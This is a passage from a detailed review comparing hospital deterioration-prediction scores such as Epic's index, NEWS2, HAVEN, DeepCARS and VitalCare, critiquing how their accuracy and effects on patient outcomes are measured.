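The index's AUROC was 0.021 lower than that of NEWS at Yale, but higher than that of NEWS at Vanderbilt. The Yale difference is small compared with the effect of changing the outcome or the time window. On the same patients in Minnesota, changing the outcome from transfer to death raised the index's AUROC by 0.11, and lengthening the window from 3 to 72 hours lowered it by 0.075. Comparing the index's AUROC at one hospital with that of NEWS at another therefore gives almost no evidence about which is better.

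Within one study, changing the outcome or window affects both scores, and it can reverse their ranking only if it affects one more than the other. Calls to the rapid response team are the most likely cause of such a reversal. Epic trained its index partly on these calls, while the developers of NEWS tested their score on deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions. These calls made up two-thirds of the recorded events in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, the Vanderbilt study, and none of those in the Yale study.

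Timing can't explain why the index did worse at Yale, because the comparison used Epic's update times, which should have favoured it. The version of NEWS also probably matters little. Cummings and colleagues chose the original for their 2021 study because of evidence that it outperformed NEWS2 in patients at risk of respiratory failure, but the two versions performed almost equally at Yale.

### When staff can see the score

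Studies also differ in whether the score was already in use, as Epic's was at Yale, and this can raise or lower the measured precision. Suppose 100 patients reach the alert threshold and 30 of them would go to intensive care if nobody knew their scores. The precision is 30 per cent. If staff receive the alerts and treat 10 of the 30 well enough to keep them on the ward, only 20 transfers follow, and the precision falls to 20 per cent because the alerts worked. If staff instead move 10 of the other 70 patients to intensive care as a precaution, the precision rises to 40 per cent, although the model's predictions are no better.

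Researchers call this a feedback or treatment effect, and it affects the scores in a comparison unequally. If staff see Epic's index and researchers calculate NEWS afterwards, the index's alerts change the outcomes of the patients it flagged. Those changes affect the results for NEWS only where NEWS would have flagged the same patients. When the outcome includes calls to the rapid response team, as at Vanderbilt, the bias mostly favours the score that staff can see.

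Running the score silently, as in Minnesota, removes the problem, but patients get no benefit from the alerts in the meantime, so hospitals rarely do it for long. Once alerts are live, it is more useful to ask whether they change what happens to patients.

### Stanford: comparing patients on either side of the threshold

Gallo and colleagues studied alerts that Stanford Hospital introduced in four general medical units during 2021. When a patient's index reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The hospital had chosen 65 after testing the index on 6,232 of its patients, where that threshold had a precision and a recall of 20 per cent each.

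Patients with alerts are sicker than those without, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The team instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores peak just below and just above the alert threshold of 65. A patient who peaks at 64.8 is almost as sick as one who peaks at 65.2, and a slightly different pulse reading could have swapped them, but only the second triggers the alert. If the rate of bad outcomes drops suddenly at 65, the alert is the most plausible cause.

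For each stay, the researchers took the highest score recorded before any deterioration. Of 9,938 patients, they kept the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold of 65. They fitted one line to the event rates below 65 and another to those above, giving more weight to patients closer to 65. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
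|---|---|---|
| Team call, intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| The same, or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Team call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Several checks support attributing the result in the first row to the alerts. Patients on the two sides of the threshold had similar ages and nearly identical scores for other illnesses. Patients were not bunched on one side, as they might have been if someone had manipulated the scores. The researchers also ran the same analysis on 1,731 patients whose scores the software had calculated without sending alerts. If something other than the alert caused a drop at 65, it should have appeared in this group too. The estimate was a rise of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1, so a drop of 10 points is unlikely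 to have existed without the alerts.

The estimate is imprecise. Its interval nearly touches zero, and it includes zero when the researchers widen the range of scores to more than 9 points either side of the threshold. Using each patient's highest score is also a problem, because the alert can affect it. Suppose a patient would have climbed to 75 and then gone to intensive care, but treatment after the alert stops the climb at 67. That patient now counts as a success in the group just above 65, which makes the group less comparable with the one just below. Gallo and colleagues expected any such bias to hide a benefit, but this kind would exaggerate the effect at the threshold. They found little delay between a patient's first score of 65 and the highest one, which suggests that such cases were rare.

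Escalations also depend on staff decisions. A nurse and doctor who have just reviewed a patient together may feel less need to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is no better. The result for deaths doesn't settle whether patients benefited, because its interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The study also tested the index together with an alert and a checklist, and sent no alerts from NEWS, so it doesn't show whether a free score with the same checklist would have done as well.

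The finding does indicate the size of the feedback problem. In these units, patients just above 65 had fewer escalations than patients just below, so anyone who measured the index's accuracy there would conclude that it ranked those patients in the wrong order.

### New Jersey: fewer deaths among high-risk patients

The largest reported benefit comes from a study by RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, and Rutgers University, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients in two large academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three non-teaching hospitals. After the hospitals introduced alerts from the index, the share of high-risk patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent. The odds of death, adjusted for differences in risk, fell by 18 per cent.

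When a patient's score rose above 60, the threshold for high risk, the software sent a message directly to the phones of the rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the hospitals had chosen to alert this team, rather than the ward nurse or doctor, to avoid delays and extra work. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the software held back alerts for patients already receiving intensive or comfort care, and for those with another rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The share of high-risk stays in which the team was called rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

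The rise in calls shows how the feedback problem can also make a score look more accurate than it is. A study that counted calls as deterioration would have recorded about 50% more correct alerts after the rollout, even if the index's predictions were no better.

These figures compare patients before and after a change, so anything else that changed in the same period could have contributed. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) describes a wider campaign against hospital deaths that included a sepsis alert, standard treatment orders for sepsis, reviews of individual deaths, better ventilator care, and attention to the number of intensive care staff and beds. Andy Anderson, the system's chief medical officer and an author of the *NEJM AI* study, told Cheney in June 2024 that mortality had fallen by 20 per cent over two years. The index had been live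 throughout the system only since March 2024, after a pilot at one hospital in May 2023 and tests at three more, so most hospitals did not have the alerts for most of the period in which deaths fell.

The effect also looks large for the extra work. The adjusted reduction in odds, applied to the original death rate, amounts to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while the teams saw about 12 more of every 100. If the additional visits caused the whole benefit, about one in four saved a life. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier visits to patients the teams would have seen anyway, but the other improvements probably explain part of it.

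The researchers attribute the result to staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author and the health system's chief medical information officer, credits the partnership around the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Several authors ran the programme they were evaluating, though others came from the Rutgers School of Public Health.

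A change in who counted as high-risk could also lower the death rate. Suppose 1,000 patients cross a score of 60 in the first period and 231 of them die, a death rate of 23.1 per cent. In the second period, nurses record their assessments more fully and measure patients more often, so 242 milder cases briefly cross 60 as well, and all of them survive. The death rate falls to 18.6 per cent (231 of 1,242), although the number of deaths is the same.

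The group does seem to have changed. The raw fall in the odds of death was 24 per cent, and the adjusted fall was 18 per cent. Measured differences between the earlier and later patients therefore seem to account for about a quarter of the apparent gain, and adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. RWJBarnabas was also still installing Epic's record system in its hospitals, with completion due in October 2024, and the index's scores depend on what staff enter in the new system and how promptly they enter it.

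Other changes could make the alerts look less effective. If ward staff saw scores in the middle band, from 30 to 59, and treated those patients sooner, the mildest cases would never have reached 60, and the remaining high-risk group would have been sicker. Hospital deaths can also fall because more dying patients go to a hospice, and a visit from a critical-care team might encourage this by prompting a conversation about what the patient wants.

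Researchers could use the staggered rollout to separate these explanations. In late 2023, four hospitals had the alerts and the others did not, but all were taking part in the wider campaign, so researchers could compare changes in deaths between the two groups over those months. Counting deaths among all ward patients, rather than only those who scored above 60, would also remove the effect of any change in which patients passed that threshold.

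## HAVEN and Wigan: comparisons with NEWS in British hospitals, and the choice of outcome

Most comparisons count a death as a deterioration even when staff expected it and an alert could have done little for the patient. Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Deteriorating Patients in the Hospital*, left deaths out when they trained HAVEN, a British deterioration model. It predicts only cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care, because treatment might still reverse these.

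### HAVEN against NEWS

HAVEN stands for Hospital-wide Alerting via Electronic Noticeboard. Its developers trained gradient-boosted trees on 230,415 admissions to a Portsmouth hospital between 2012 and 2015. They tested the model on 266,295 admissions to the same hospital and three in Oxford in 2016 and 2017. HAVEN still performed best when they analysed the Oxford hospitals alone.

Besides vital signs and blood results, the model uses age, sex, a frailty score and 30 groups of long-term illness. Because diagnosis codes for an admission arrive only after discharge, the developers took diagnoses from each patient's admissions in the previous two years. A live system could do the same, but a patient new to the hospital would appear to have no long-term illness.

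The researchers recalculated every score whenever a new measurement arrived and checked whether an event followed within 24 hours. They excluded scores from the emergency department.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| HAVEN | 0.901 | 0.080 |
| LAPS-2, a laboratory-based score | 0.863 | 0.031 |
| NEWS combined with blood tests | 0.860 | 0.029 |
| NEWS | 0.842 | 0.028 |
| MEWS | 0.836 | 0.031 |
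| eCART, an earlier version | 0.796 | 0.026 |

HAVEN's AUROC was 0.059 higher than that of NEWS, a lead close to eCART's at Yale, but HAVEN's AUPRC was almost three times that of NEWS. Adding blood tests to NEWS raised its AUROC by 0.018 and hardly changed its AUPRC, so most of HAVEN's advantage among the highest-scoring patients must come from its other inputs or its method.

Pimentel and colleagues compared the systems by admission, setting each threshold to give a precision of 10 per cent, so that staff would assess ten patients for each true case. HAVEN detected 42 per cent of events up to 48 hours ahead. LAPS-2 detected 22 per cent, and NEWS performed about as well as LAPS-2. For events at least 12 hours away, HAVEN detected 27 per cent and LAPS-2 detected 14 per cent.

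At equal precision, the model that finds more events also flags more patients for staff to assess. If all 3,105 admissions with an event entered the calculation, HAVEN flagged about 13,000 admissions to find 1,300 events, and NEWS flagged about 6,800 to find 680. A hospital that could not do the extra assessments would have to raise HAVEN's threshold, and would get higher precision instead of higher recall. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ten assessments per true case is still a lot of work. They also found that HAVEN had a higher net benefit than the other scores over a range of thresholds.

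### What counting expected deaths does to the numbers

Pimentel and colleagues cite an estimate that only 3.6 per cent of deaths in British hospitals are avoidable. At that rate, staff could have prevented about 280 of the 7,880 deaths in the test data. Counting every death would have more than doubled the number of events, and no alert could have prevented most of the added deaths.

In an invented example of 100 patients, 90 are stable, 5 have a deterioration that treatment could reverse, and 5 are dying and receiving palliative care. Among the stable patients, 72 score 2 on NEWS and 18 score 6. The patients with reversible deterioration all score 5, and the dying patients all score 9. Each patient with reversible deterioration therefore outscores 72 of the 90 stable patients, and each dying patient outscores all 90.

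| How the study treats the dying patients | AUROC | Precision at NEWS 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.80 | 22% (5 of 23) |
| Counts their deaths as events | 0.90 | 36% (10 of 28) |
| Keeps them in as non-events | 0.76 | 18% (5 of 28) |

Every row has the same patients with the same scores, and an alert could help only the same five of them. Counting the deaths can also make a real improvement look smaller. If a better model raised the AUROC in the first row from 0.80 to 0.90, it would raise the AUROC in the second row only from 0.90 to 0.95.

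Real data show the same pattern. *Predicting clinical deterioration in the hospital* (2013) compared four logistic regression models built on the records of 59,643 ward patients at an American academic hospital. Three models were trained to predict death, cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care respectively, and the fourth to predict any of the three. When each model was tested on every outcome, the AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.82 for death, 0.74 to 0.76 for cardiac arrest and 0.68 to 0.71 for transfer. Transfers were the hardest to predict, whichever outcome the model was trained on. They also dominated the combined outcome, because they outnumbered deaths by 2,638 to 291.

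The main comparisons handle expected deaths in four different ways:

| Study | Does death on the ward count? | Patients receiving end-of-life care |
|---|---|---|
| Edelson and colleagues, Yale | Yes | Included |
| Byrd and colleagues, Minnesota | Yes, unless it followed an order for comfort care | Included until that order |
| Joshi and colleagues, Wigan | Yes | Excluded |
| Pimentel and colleagues, HAVEN | No | Included |

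HAVEN's test matches the third row of the invented example, because a high score in a dying patient counts as a false alert. This probably hurts NEWS more than HAVEN. Very frail patients seldom go to intensive care, so a model that uses data on frailty can learn to rank them lower, while NEWS cannot. Some of HAVEN's lead may therefore come from predicting whom doctors send to intensive care, which is useful to a critical care team, rather than from detecting illness better.

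### The drawbacks of using intensive care as the outcome

Leaving out deaths makes the outcome depend more on staff decisions about who goes to intensive care. The outcome also depends on limits on treatment, since patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation will rarely have a recorded cardiac arrest. HAVEN's predicted risk falls on average in patients over 80, although they are hardly less likely to become seriously ill.

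How hospitals record admissions also affects the results. HAVEN had an AUROC of 0.921 for unplanned intensive care admissions and 0.807 for cardiac arrests, whereas in the 2013 study the AUROC was higher for cardiac arrests. Pimentel and colleagues excluded admissions within 24 hours of surgery. When they included them, every score did worse, especially at the Oxford hospital for cancer and kidney transplants. Staff there routinely send stable patients to intensive care after some operations and record the admissions as unplanned.

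Malycha, Redfern and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a digital system to predict unplanned admissions*, looked at what happens to the patients HAVEN ranks highest. On 27 mornings in 2019, they noted the five ward patients with the highest live scores at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. An intensive care consultant read the notes at least 48 hours later. Of 134 patients, only five had gone to intensive care. The other 129, all false positives by HAVEN's own definition, fell into four groups:

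- 47 were mostly frail and had agreed limits on treatment.
- 38 were unstable but recovered with ward treatment such as fluids or antibiotics.
- 37 were unstable and went to another specialist team, such as cardiology.
- 7 were stable.

So 122 of the 129 were ill. Only three other ward patients went to intensive care in the study period, which means even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of about 6 per cent. However, the consultant belonged to the team that built HAVEN, and nobody reviewed the five patients with the highest NEWS each morning, who might have been just as ill.

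### Counting urgent treatment

An alert should find patients like the 38 who recovered on the ward, but under HAVEN's outcome, alerts for them count as errors. One remedy is to include urgent treatment in the outcome.

Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, tested how well the score identified patients who needed urgent treatment among 3,990 patients at a Sheffield emergency department. Two specialists read the records of possible cases and decided whether each patient had received, or should have received, a treatment that could not wait, so the outcome includes patients whom staff missed. NEWS2 on arrival had an AUROC of 0.807 for needing such treatment and 0.865 for death within seven days, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.09). A score of 5 or more identified 52 per cent of the patients who needed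 urgent treatment, and about one in four flagged patients needed it. Of the 45 patients who needed emergency surgery, antibiotics for an open fracture, an insulin infusion or the resetting of a limb-threatening injury, 37 scored 4 or less, presumably because such problems may not affect the vital signs at first.

A Belgian team counted urgent treatment as part of the outcome when it tested a Geriatric Early Warning Score, GEWS, that nurses can calculate by hand. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, followed 511 frail patients with a median age of 85 in three hospitals. GEWS has different bands from NEWS, gives more points for higher oxygen flow, and adds points for pain and agitation. A temperature of 38.2 °C scores 3 instead of 1, and a saturation of 92 per cent scores 0 instead of 2. The outcome was any of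 these events within 12 hours: unexpected death, transfer to intensive care or a similar unit, an unexpected move to palliative care, or urgent treatment such as antibiotics, fluids or oxygen.

| | GEWS | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all 348 events | 0.796 | 0.732 |
| AUPRC, all 348 events | 0.412 | 0.305 |
| Alerts per true one, threshold 5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| AUROC, the 31 life-threatening events | 0.847 | 0.806 |

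These AUPRCs are far above HAVEN's 0.080, partly because events were more common. The published recall, specificity and precision imply that an event followed about 6 per cent of the Belgian observations. The researchers also dropped observations taken 12 to 24 hours before an event, which are often borderline. Within the study, GEWS is clearly ahead.

That lead comes from the urgent treatments, which made up 317 of the 348 events. For the life-threatening events alone, the differences in AUROC (p = 0.24) and AUPRC (p = 0.995) were not statistically significant. Baeyens and colleagues take this to mean that GEWS is no worse than NEWS for these events, but 31 events are too few to establish that. GEWS may also do better on treatments partly because it predicts what a geriatrician will prescribe, since it gives more points for fever and doctors often give antibiotics to patients with a fever.

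### The Wigan model

Joshi and colleagues counted deaths and transfers to intensive care or high-dependency units at one hospital. They used a Cox model, which estimates a patient's hazard, the rate at which deterioration occurs at a given moment among patients who have not yet deteriorated:

hazard at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*b*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *b*₂*x*₂(*t*) + …)

The baseline *h*₀(*t*) is the same for all patients, and the inputs *x*(*t*) change as staff enter new measurements. Whenever a patient deteriorates, the fitting procedure compares that patient's current values with those of everyone still at risk. Patients who go home are included until their discharge. The software uses only the sum in the exponent as its score, which ranks patients but is not a probability, and the researchers report no calibration.

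The developers trained the model on 32,787 admissions from January 2022 to July 2024. They also tried logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, with several ways of balancing the data, and report that all did worse than NEWS2. This is surprising given HAVEN, which also used gradient-boosted trees on a similar number of events. They give no figures for these models, so the reason is unclear.

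From November 2024 to January 2025 the model ran live on 2,625 patients, of whom 52 died and 34 went to intensive care or high dependency.

| Score and threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model, red alert (80) | 14% | 60% |
| Model, amber alert (50) | 20% | 45% |
| NEWS2 9 | 18% | 23% |
| NEWS2 8 | 27% | 19% |
| NEWS2 7 | 38% | 16% |

The headline result compares the model's red alerts, which have a precision of 60 per cent, with NEWS2 at a threshold of 7, which has a precision of 16 per cent but nearly three times the recall. Comparing amber alerts with NEWS2 at 9 is fairer because their recall is similar, and there the model's precision is about twice as high.

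The researchers then extended the evaluation to September 2025, with 11,048 patients and 315 deteriorations. The table pairs each NEWS2 threshold with the model threshold with the closest recall.

| NEWS2 threshold | Recall | Precision | Model threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | 11% | 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 8 | 24% | 13% | 30 | 27% | 20% |
| 9 | 18% | 18% | 50 | 17% | 29% |
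| 10 | 13% | 21% | 70 | 13% | 35% |

At the recall NEWS2 reaches at the College's emergency threshold, the model raises about 7 alerts for each true one, compared with about 9 for NEWS2. The model's advantage is larger at stricter thresholds, but there both miss more than four in five cases. Precision for red alerts was 60 per cent in the first three months and 39 per cent over the whole period. The live test had fewer than the 100 events usually recommended, so the early figure was probably high by chance.

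The percentages seem to refer to individual scores rather than patients, because no whole number out of 86 patients gives a recall of 18 per cent. The counting rule was also lenient, because an alert 12 to 24 hours before a deterioration counted as correct, but the lack of an alert in that period did not count as a miss. The same rule applied to both methods, so the comparison with NEWS2 is still valid. Joshi and colleagues also claim higher recall than eCARTv5 at similar precision, but that comparison is not valid because the counting rules, outcomes and event rates differed.

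The model's scores also reflect local decisions. Greater age and frailty lower the score, which the researchers attribute partly to limits on who goes to intensive care. Transfers and emergency operations made up three-quarters of the training events, but deaths made up 60 per cent of the events in the live test. Age would relate differently to recorded deterioration in a hospital with different limits, and nobody has yet tested the model elsewhere.

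### Testing against NEWS where staff already use it

Staff in Wigan were acting on NEWS2 throughout the test, so the feedback problem that affects Epic's index could arise here too. Successful treatment could explain the whole gap between amber alerts and NEWS2 at 9 only if staff had prevented about half of the deteriorations that NEWS2 flagged and none of those that the model flagged. The second condition is implausible because the model uses NEWS2 and its 12-hour trend as inputs. There is also little evidence that acting on NEWS2 prevents so many deteriorations. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, note that few studies have investigated whether using the score improves patients' outcomes. Prevention therefore probably makes NEWS look somewhat worse than it is, without accounting for the models' lead. Transfers prompted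 by a high NEWS make it look better.

Nurses also measure patients with a high NEWS more often, so those patients carry more weight in a study that counts every measurement. A patient with chronic lung disease whose NEWS stays at 5 can add 24 false alerts a day if measured hourly, while a stable patient measured every 12 hours adds two true negatives. This bias could affect HAVEN's AUROC and AUPRC in either direction. Its recall of 42 per cent against about 22 is less exposed because it counts each admission once.

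The Belgian study largely avoided these problems. The researchers calculated NEWS and GEWS after the study period, and no emergency team in the three hospitals responded to either score.

### Work on refining NEWS2

A more modest alternative to building a new model is to modify the score that staff already use. Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, found 12 studies that had tried this, and in 11 the modified score predicted at least one outcome better. The most promising changes were adding age, counting how much oxygen a patient needs, and using trends. But improving on at least one outcome is an easy standard to meet. In the largest study, with 556,848 admissions, researchers added age and removed blood pressure, consciousness, temperature and oxygen data. The new score was better at predicting transfers to intensive care but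 worse at predicting death.

Complexity is a further reason to prefer small changes. Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a score from trends in the vital signs of patients with lung disease. In *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, they argue that HAVEN's many inputs could make it hard for clinicians to interpret and for hospitals to adopt.

The Royal College of Physicians gave 2022 as the review date for its NEWS2 report, but the 2017 version is still in use. In Scotland, the *3-year scoping report* (2026), a literature check by the national guideline body, SIGN, records that the chair favours reviewing the guideline on deteriorating patients but is unsure of the timing.

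The Newcastle project of Plummer and colleagues is the most direct attempt at a successor to NEWS. The team planned to use hospital records from December 2018 to June 2024 to find better inputs and weights, with results due by the end of 2026. They hope to introduce the new score across the United Kingdom by 2029 and to run large trials of its effect on patients. The outcomes include death, cardiac arrest, sepsis and unplanned critical care admission, and the protocol does not separate expected deaths from others. The planned performance measures are accuracy, precision, F1 and the AUROC, with no mention of calibration or net benefit.

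## DeepCARS in Korea: predicting a very rare event

DeepCARS, a Korean model, predicts cardiac arrest on a general ward within the next 24 hours, a rarer outcome than the one HAVEN predicts. In the hospitals that have tested it, ward arrests occurred in about one or two of every 1,000 admissions. VUNO, a company in Seoul, sells the system, and Korean regulators approved it as a medical device in 2021.

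DeepCARS uses only blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature, the patient's age and the time of each measurement (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system*). The times show how long the patient has been in hospital and how closely nurses are monitoring them. The model doesn't use blood tests. It also leaves out oxygen saturation, oxygen treatment and consciousness, all of which count towards NEWS.

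DeepCARS is a recurrent neural network, like the Pennsylvania model. Each time a nurse records vital signs, the network uses them to update a numerical summary of the patient's readings so far and produces a score from 0 to 100. A pulse of 110 can therefore affect the score differently after a day of similar readings than after a day of readings around 70.

The developers trained the network on records from two hospitals and tested it on records from the following six months. *An Algorithm Based on Deep Learning for Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018) reports an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.780 for a random forest and 0.603 for MEWS. The AUPRC was 0.044 for the network and 0.003 for MEWS. The network was far better than MEWS, but on average fewer than one in 20 of its alerts would have been correct.

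### The test in four hospitals

Cho and colleagues ran DeepCARS live for three months from October 2021 in four university hospitals with 5,041 beds, alongside MEWS, NEWS and alarm limits for single measurements. Rapid response teams saw the alarms from all four methods and decided whether to act.

Of 55,083 patients, 50 had a cardiac arrest (0.90 per 1,000 admissions) and 355 had an unplanned transfer to intensive care (6.44 per 1,000). The main outcome was either event within 24 hours. Transfers outnumbered arrests about seven to one, so the study mostly tested how well a cardiac arrest score predicts transfers.

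DeepCARS had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.767 for NEWS and 0.756 for MEWS. Fifteen hours before the event, it had already identified 38.7 per cent of the patients, while NEWS had identified 26.5 per cent and MEWS 25.2 per cent.

The researchers excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders unless they had an event. This probably inflates the measured performance of every score, because it removes very ill patients whose alarms would have counted as false and keeps those whose alarms counted as true. Two authors, Kyung-Jae Cho and Yunseob Shin, worked for VUNO and took part in the statistical analysis, yet the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

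### Alarm counts at equal recall

At equal recall, DeepCARS raised 31 per cent as many alarms as NEWS and 53 per cent as many as MEWS. In the 2018 test, it raised 18 per cent as many as MEWS. Its advantage over MEWS was smaller in new hospitals and with transfers added to the outcome, but still large.

Cho and colleagues also measured what share of alarms led the rapid response team to act. These actions included moving the patient to intensive care, starting resuscitation, suggesting a do-not-resuscitate order, and smaller steps such as giving fluids or antibiotics. The next table applies those shares to the relative alarm counts, assuming both sets of figures refer to the same thresholds.

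| Method | Alarms, for every 100 from DeepCARS | Share followed by action | Alarms followed by action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCARS | 100 | 21.6% | 22 |
| MEWS | 187 | 15.8% | 30 |
| NEWS | 320 | 10.3% | 33 |

DeepCARS wasted less of the team's time, but NEWS led to more responses. The 220 additional NEWS alarms produced about 11 additional responses, or one for every 19 alarms. The study did not measure what those responses achieved, so it cannot show whether they were worth the extra work. The team's decisions are also an imperfect standard because its members knew which method had raised each alarm.

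### Alerts per day and per cardiac arrest

A later study at Inha University Hospital, one of the four, gives the counts needed to calculate recall and specificity for cardiac arrest alone. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 35,627 admissions in 2023 and counted an admission as flagged if its DeepCARS score ever reached 95.

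| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 95 | 46 | 2,860 | 2,906 |
| Score stayed below 95 | 24 | 32,697 | 32,721 |
| Total | 70 | 35,557 | 35,627 |

Recall was 66 per cent and specificity 92 per cent. Precision was 1.6 per cent, or 63 flagged patients for each arrest. The G-mean looks respectable at 0.78, but F1 is 0.03.

Inha had 925 beds at the time of the earlier study. At the same rates, staff at a 1,000-bed hospital would assess 8.6 newly flagged patients a day, or about 3,100 a year, and repeat alerts would add to that work. Of those 3,100 patients, 50 would have a cardiac arrest, about one a week. Another 26 patients would arrest without ever being flagged.

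These figures overstate the waste. Some flagged patients who did not have an arrest still needed intensive care or other treatment, which is why the team acted on 22 per cent of alarms in the four-hospital study. Staff at Inha also responded to the alerts and may have prevented some arrests. But even if they had prevented half the arrests among the patients they responded to, counting those arrests would raise precision to only about 2 per cent.

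The score is not a percentage risk. Of the patients who reached 95 out of 100, 1.6 per cent had a cardiac arrest. Patients who never reached 95 had an average score of 31, but only 0.07 per cent of them had one.

Among the four hospitals in the earlier study, the arrest rate ranged from 0.36 to 1.71 per 1,000 admissions. At the recall and specificity found at Inha, there would be about 330 flagged patients per arrest in the hospital with the lowest rate and about 70 in the one with the highest.

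### Why a much higher AUROC still leaves most alerts false

The four hospitals recorded 2,855,679 sets of observations in 92 days. Each day, there were about 6,200 sets and 0.9 events for every 1,000 beds.

DeepCARS has an AUROC of 0.869, so on average 13 per cent of event-free observations score higher than an observation made before an event. In a 1,000-bed hospital that is about 800 a day. For NEWS the share is 23 per cent, or about 1,400 a day. Cutting some 600 a day is a real improvement, but 800 remain and there is less than one event a day to find.

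A hospital would not accept that many alerts, so it has to set a high threshold and miss many events. Even a false positive rate of 1 per cent means 62 false alerts a day per 1,000 beds. The part of the ROC curve below that rate covers only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it can account for at most 0.01 of DeepCARS's lead of 0.102 over NEWS. At least nine-tenths of the lead therefore comes from thresholds that would raise more than 62 false alerts a day.

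If the model had kept the same recall at Inha but flagged only 46 of the 35,557 patients who had no arrest, half the flagged patients would have had one. That would have required a specificity of 99.87 per cent instead of 92.

### Do the alerts prevent cardiac arrests?

Park and colleagues divided the 2,906 flagged admissions according to what staff did after the first alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 patients within 24 hours, and 15 of these (1.06 per cent) had a cardiac arrest. The other 1,497 were classed as receiving usual care, and 31 of them (2.07 per cent) had an arrest. After adjustment, the risk was 46 per cent lower in the first group.

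The design exaggerates the benefit because patients entered the first group only if they had not arrested before staff responded. Someone who arrested an hour after the alert, before anyone came, counted as usual care. If this happened to only eight of the 31, and staff would otherwise have responded to them, moving those eight to the first group would make the arrest rates almost equal. The rapid response team also worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and many of the usual-care patients came in outside those hours, when fewer staff were on duty. Two of the authors, Cho and Mincheol Kim, have VUNO e-mail addresses.

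*DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), a study by doctors in Busan with no authors from VUNO, found the opposite pattern. It examined 830 ward patients whose score reached 91. Doctors kept 41 per cent of them under observation only, and far fewer of these patients died than of those who went to intensive care, saw a specialist or agreed to limits on treatment. The paper gives two versions of the death rates, 9.7 against 34.8 per cent and 1.8 against 38.2 per cent, but the gap is large in both. The doctors evidently chose to act on the sickest patients. Comparing patients by how staff responded therefore reflects whom staff choose to treat more than what the alert achieves.

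Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared whole periods instead. Their study covered 164,761 admissions to three smaller hospitals that had no rapid response team and introduced DeepCARS at different times. After adjustment, ward cardiac arrests fell by 21 per cent and deaths in hospital by 15 per cent. However, the main analysis did not adjust for calendar time. When the researchers matched patients within the same hospital and year, the fall in deaths was still statistically significant, but the fall in arrests was not (risk ratio 0.73, interval 0.40 to 1.32).

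A fall in deaths this large is hard to attribute to the alerts alone. There were about 170 fewer deaths, but only 1,240 admissions had an alert after the system went live, so the alerts would have had to save about one flagged patient in seven to account for the whole difference. Staff could also see scores below the threshold, which may have helped some patients, but other changes in care probably explain much of the fall. VUNO employed four of the nine authors.

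### VitalCare: a second Korean system

VitalCare, made by the Seoul company AITRICS, also uses a recurrent network. It uses vital signs and age, plus blood results, oxygen saturation and consciousness where staff have recorded them, to predict unplanned intensive care transfer, resuscitation or death within six hours. In *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* (2025), Kim, Cho and colleagues studied its introduction at the Presbyterian Medical Center in Jeonju, which had no rapid response team. The first author, Ji-hyun Kim, works for AITRICS.

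The software ran silently from December 2022 to February 2023, and staff began using it in March. On the wards, the model had an AUROC of 0.865 and an AUPRC of 0.088, compared with 0.804 and 0.018 for NEWS. The researchers then compared the silent period with the following winter.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code Blue calls per 1,000 patients (2019–2022 average, then 2023) | 10.57 | 7.93 |
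| Unplanned intensive care transfers per 1,000 admissions (winters) | 69.4 | 60.7 |
| Deaths per 1,000 admissions (winters) | 19.7 | 16.8 |
| Ward stays of nine days or more (winters) | 26.9% | 24.7% |
| Intensive care stays of four days or more (winters) | 28.9% | 31.0% |

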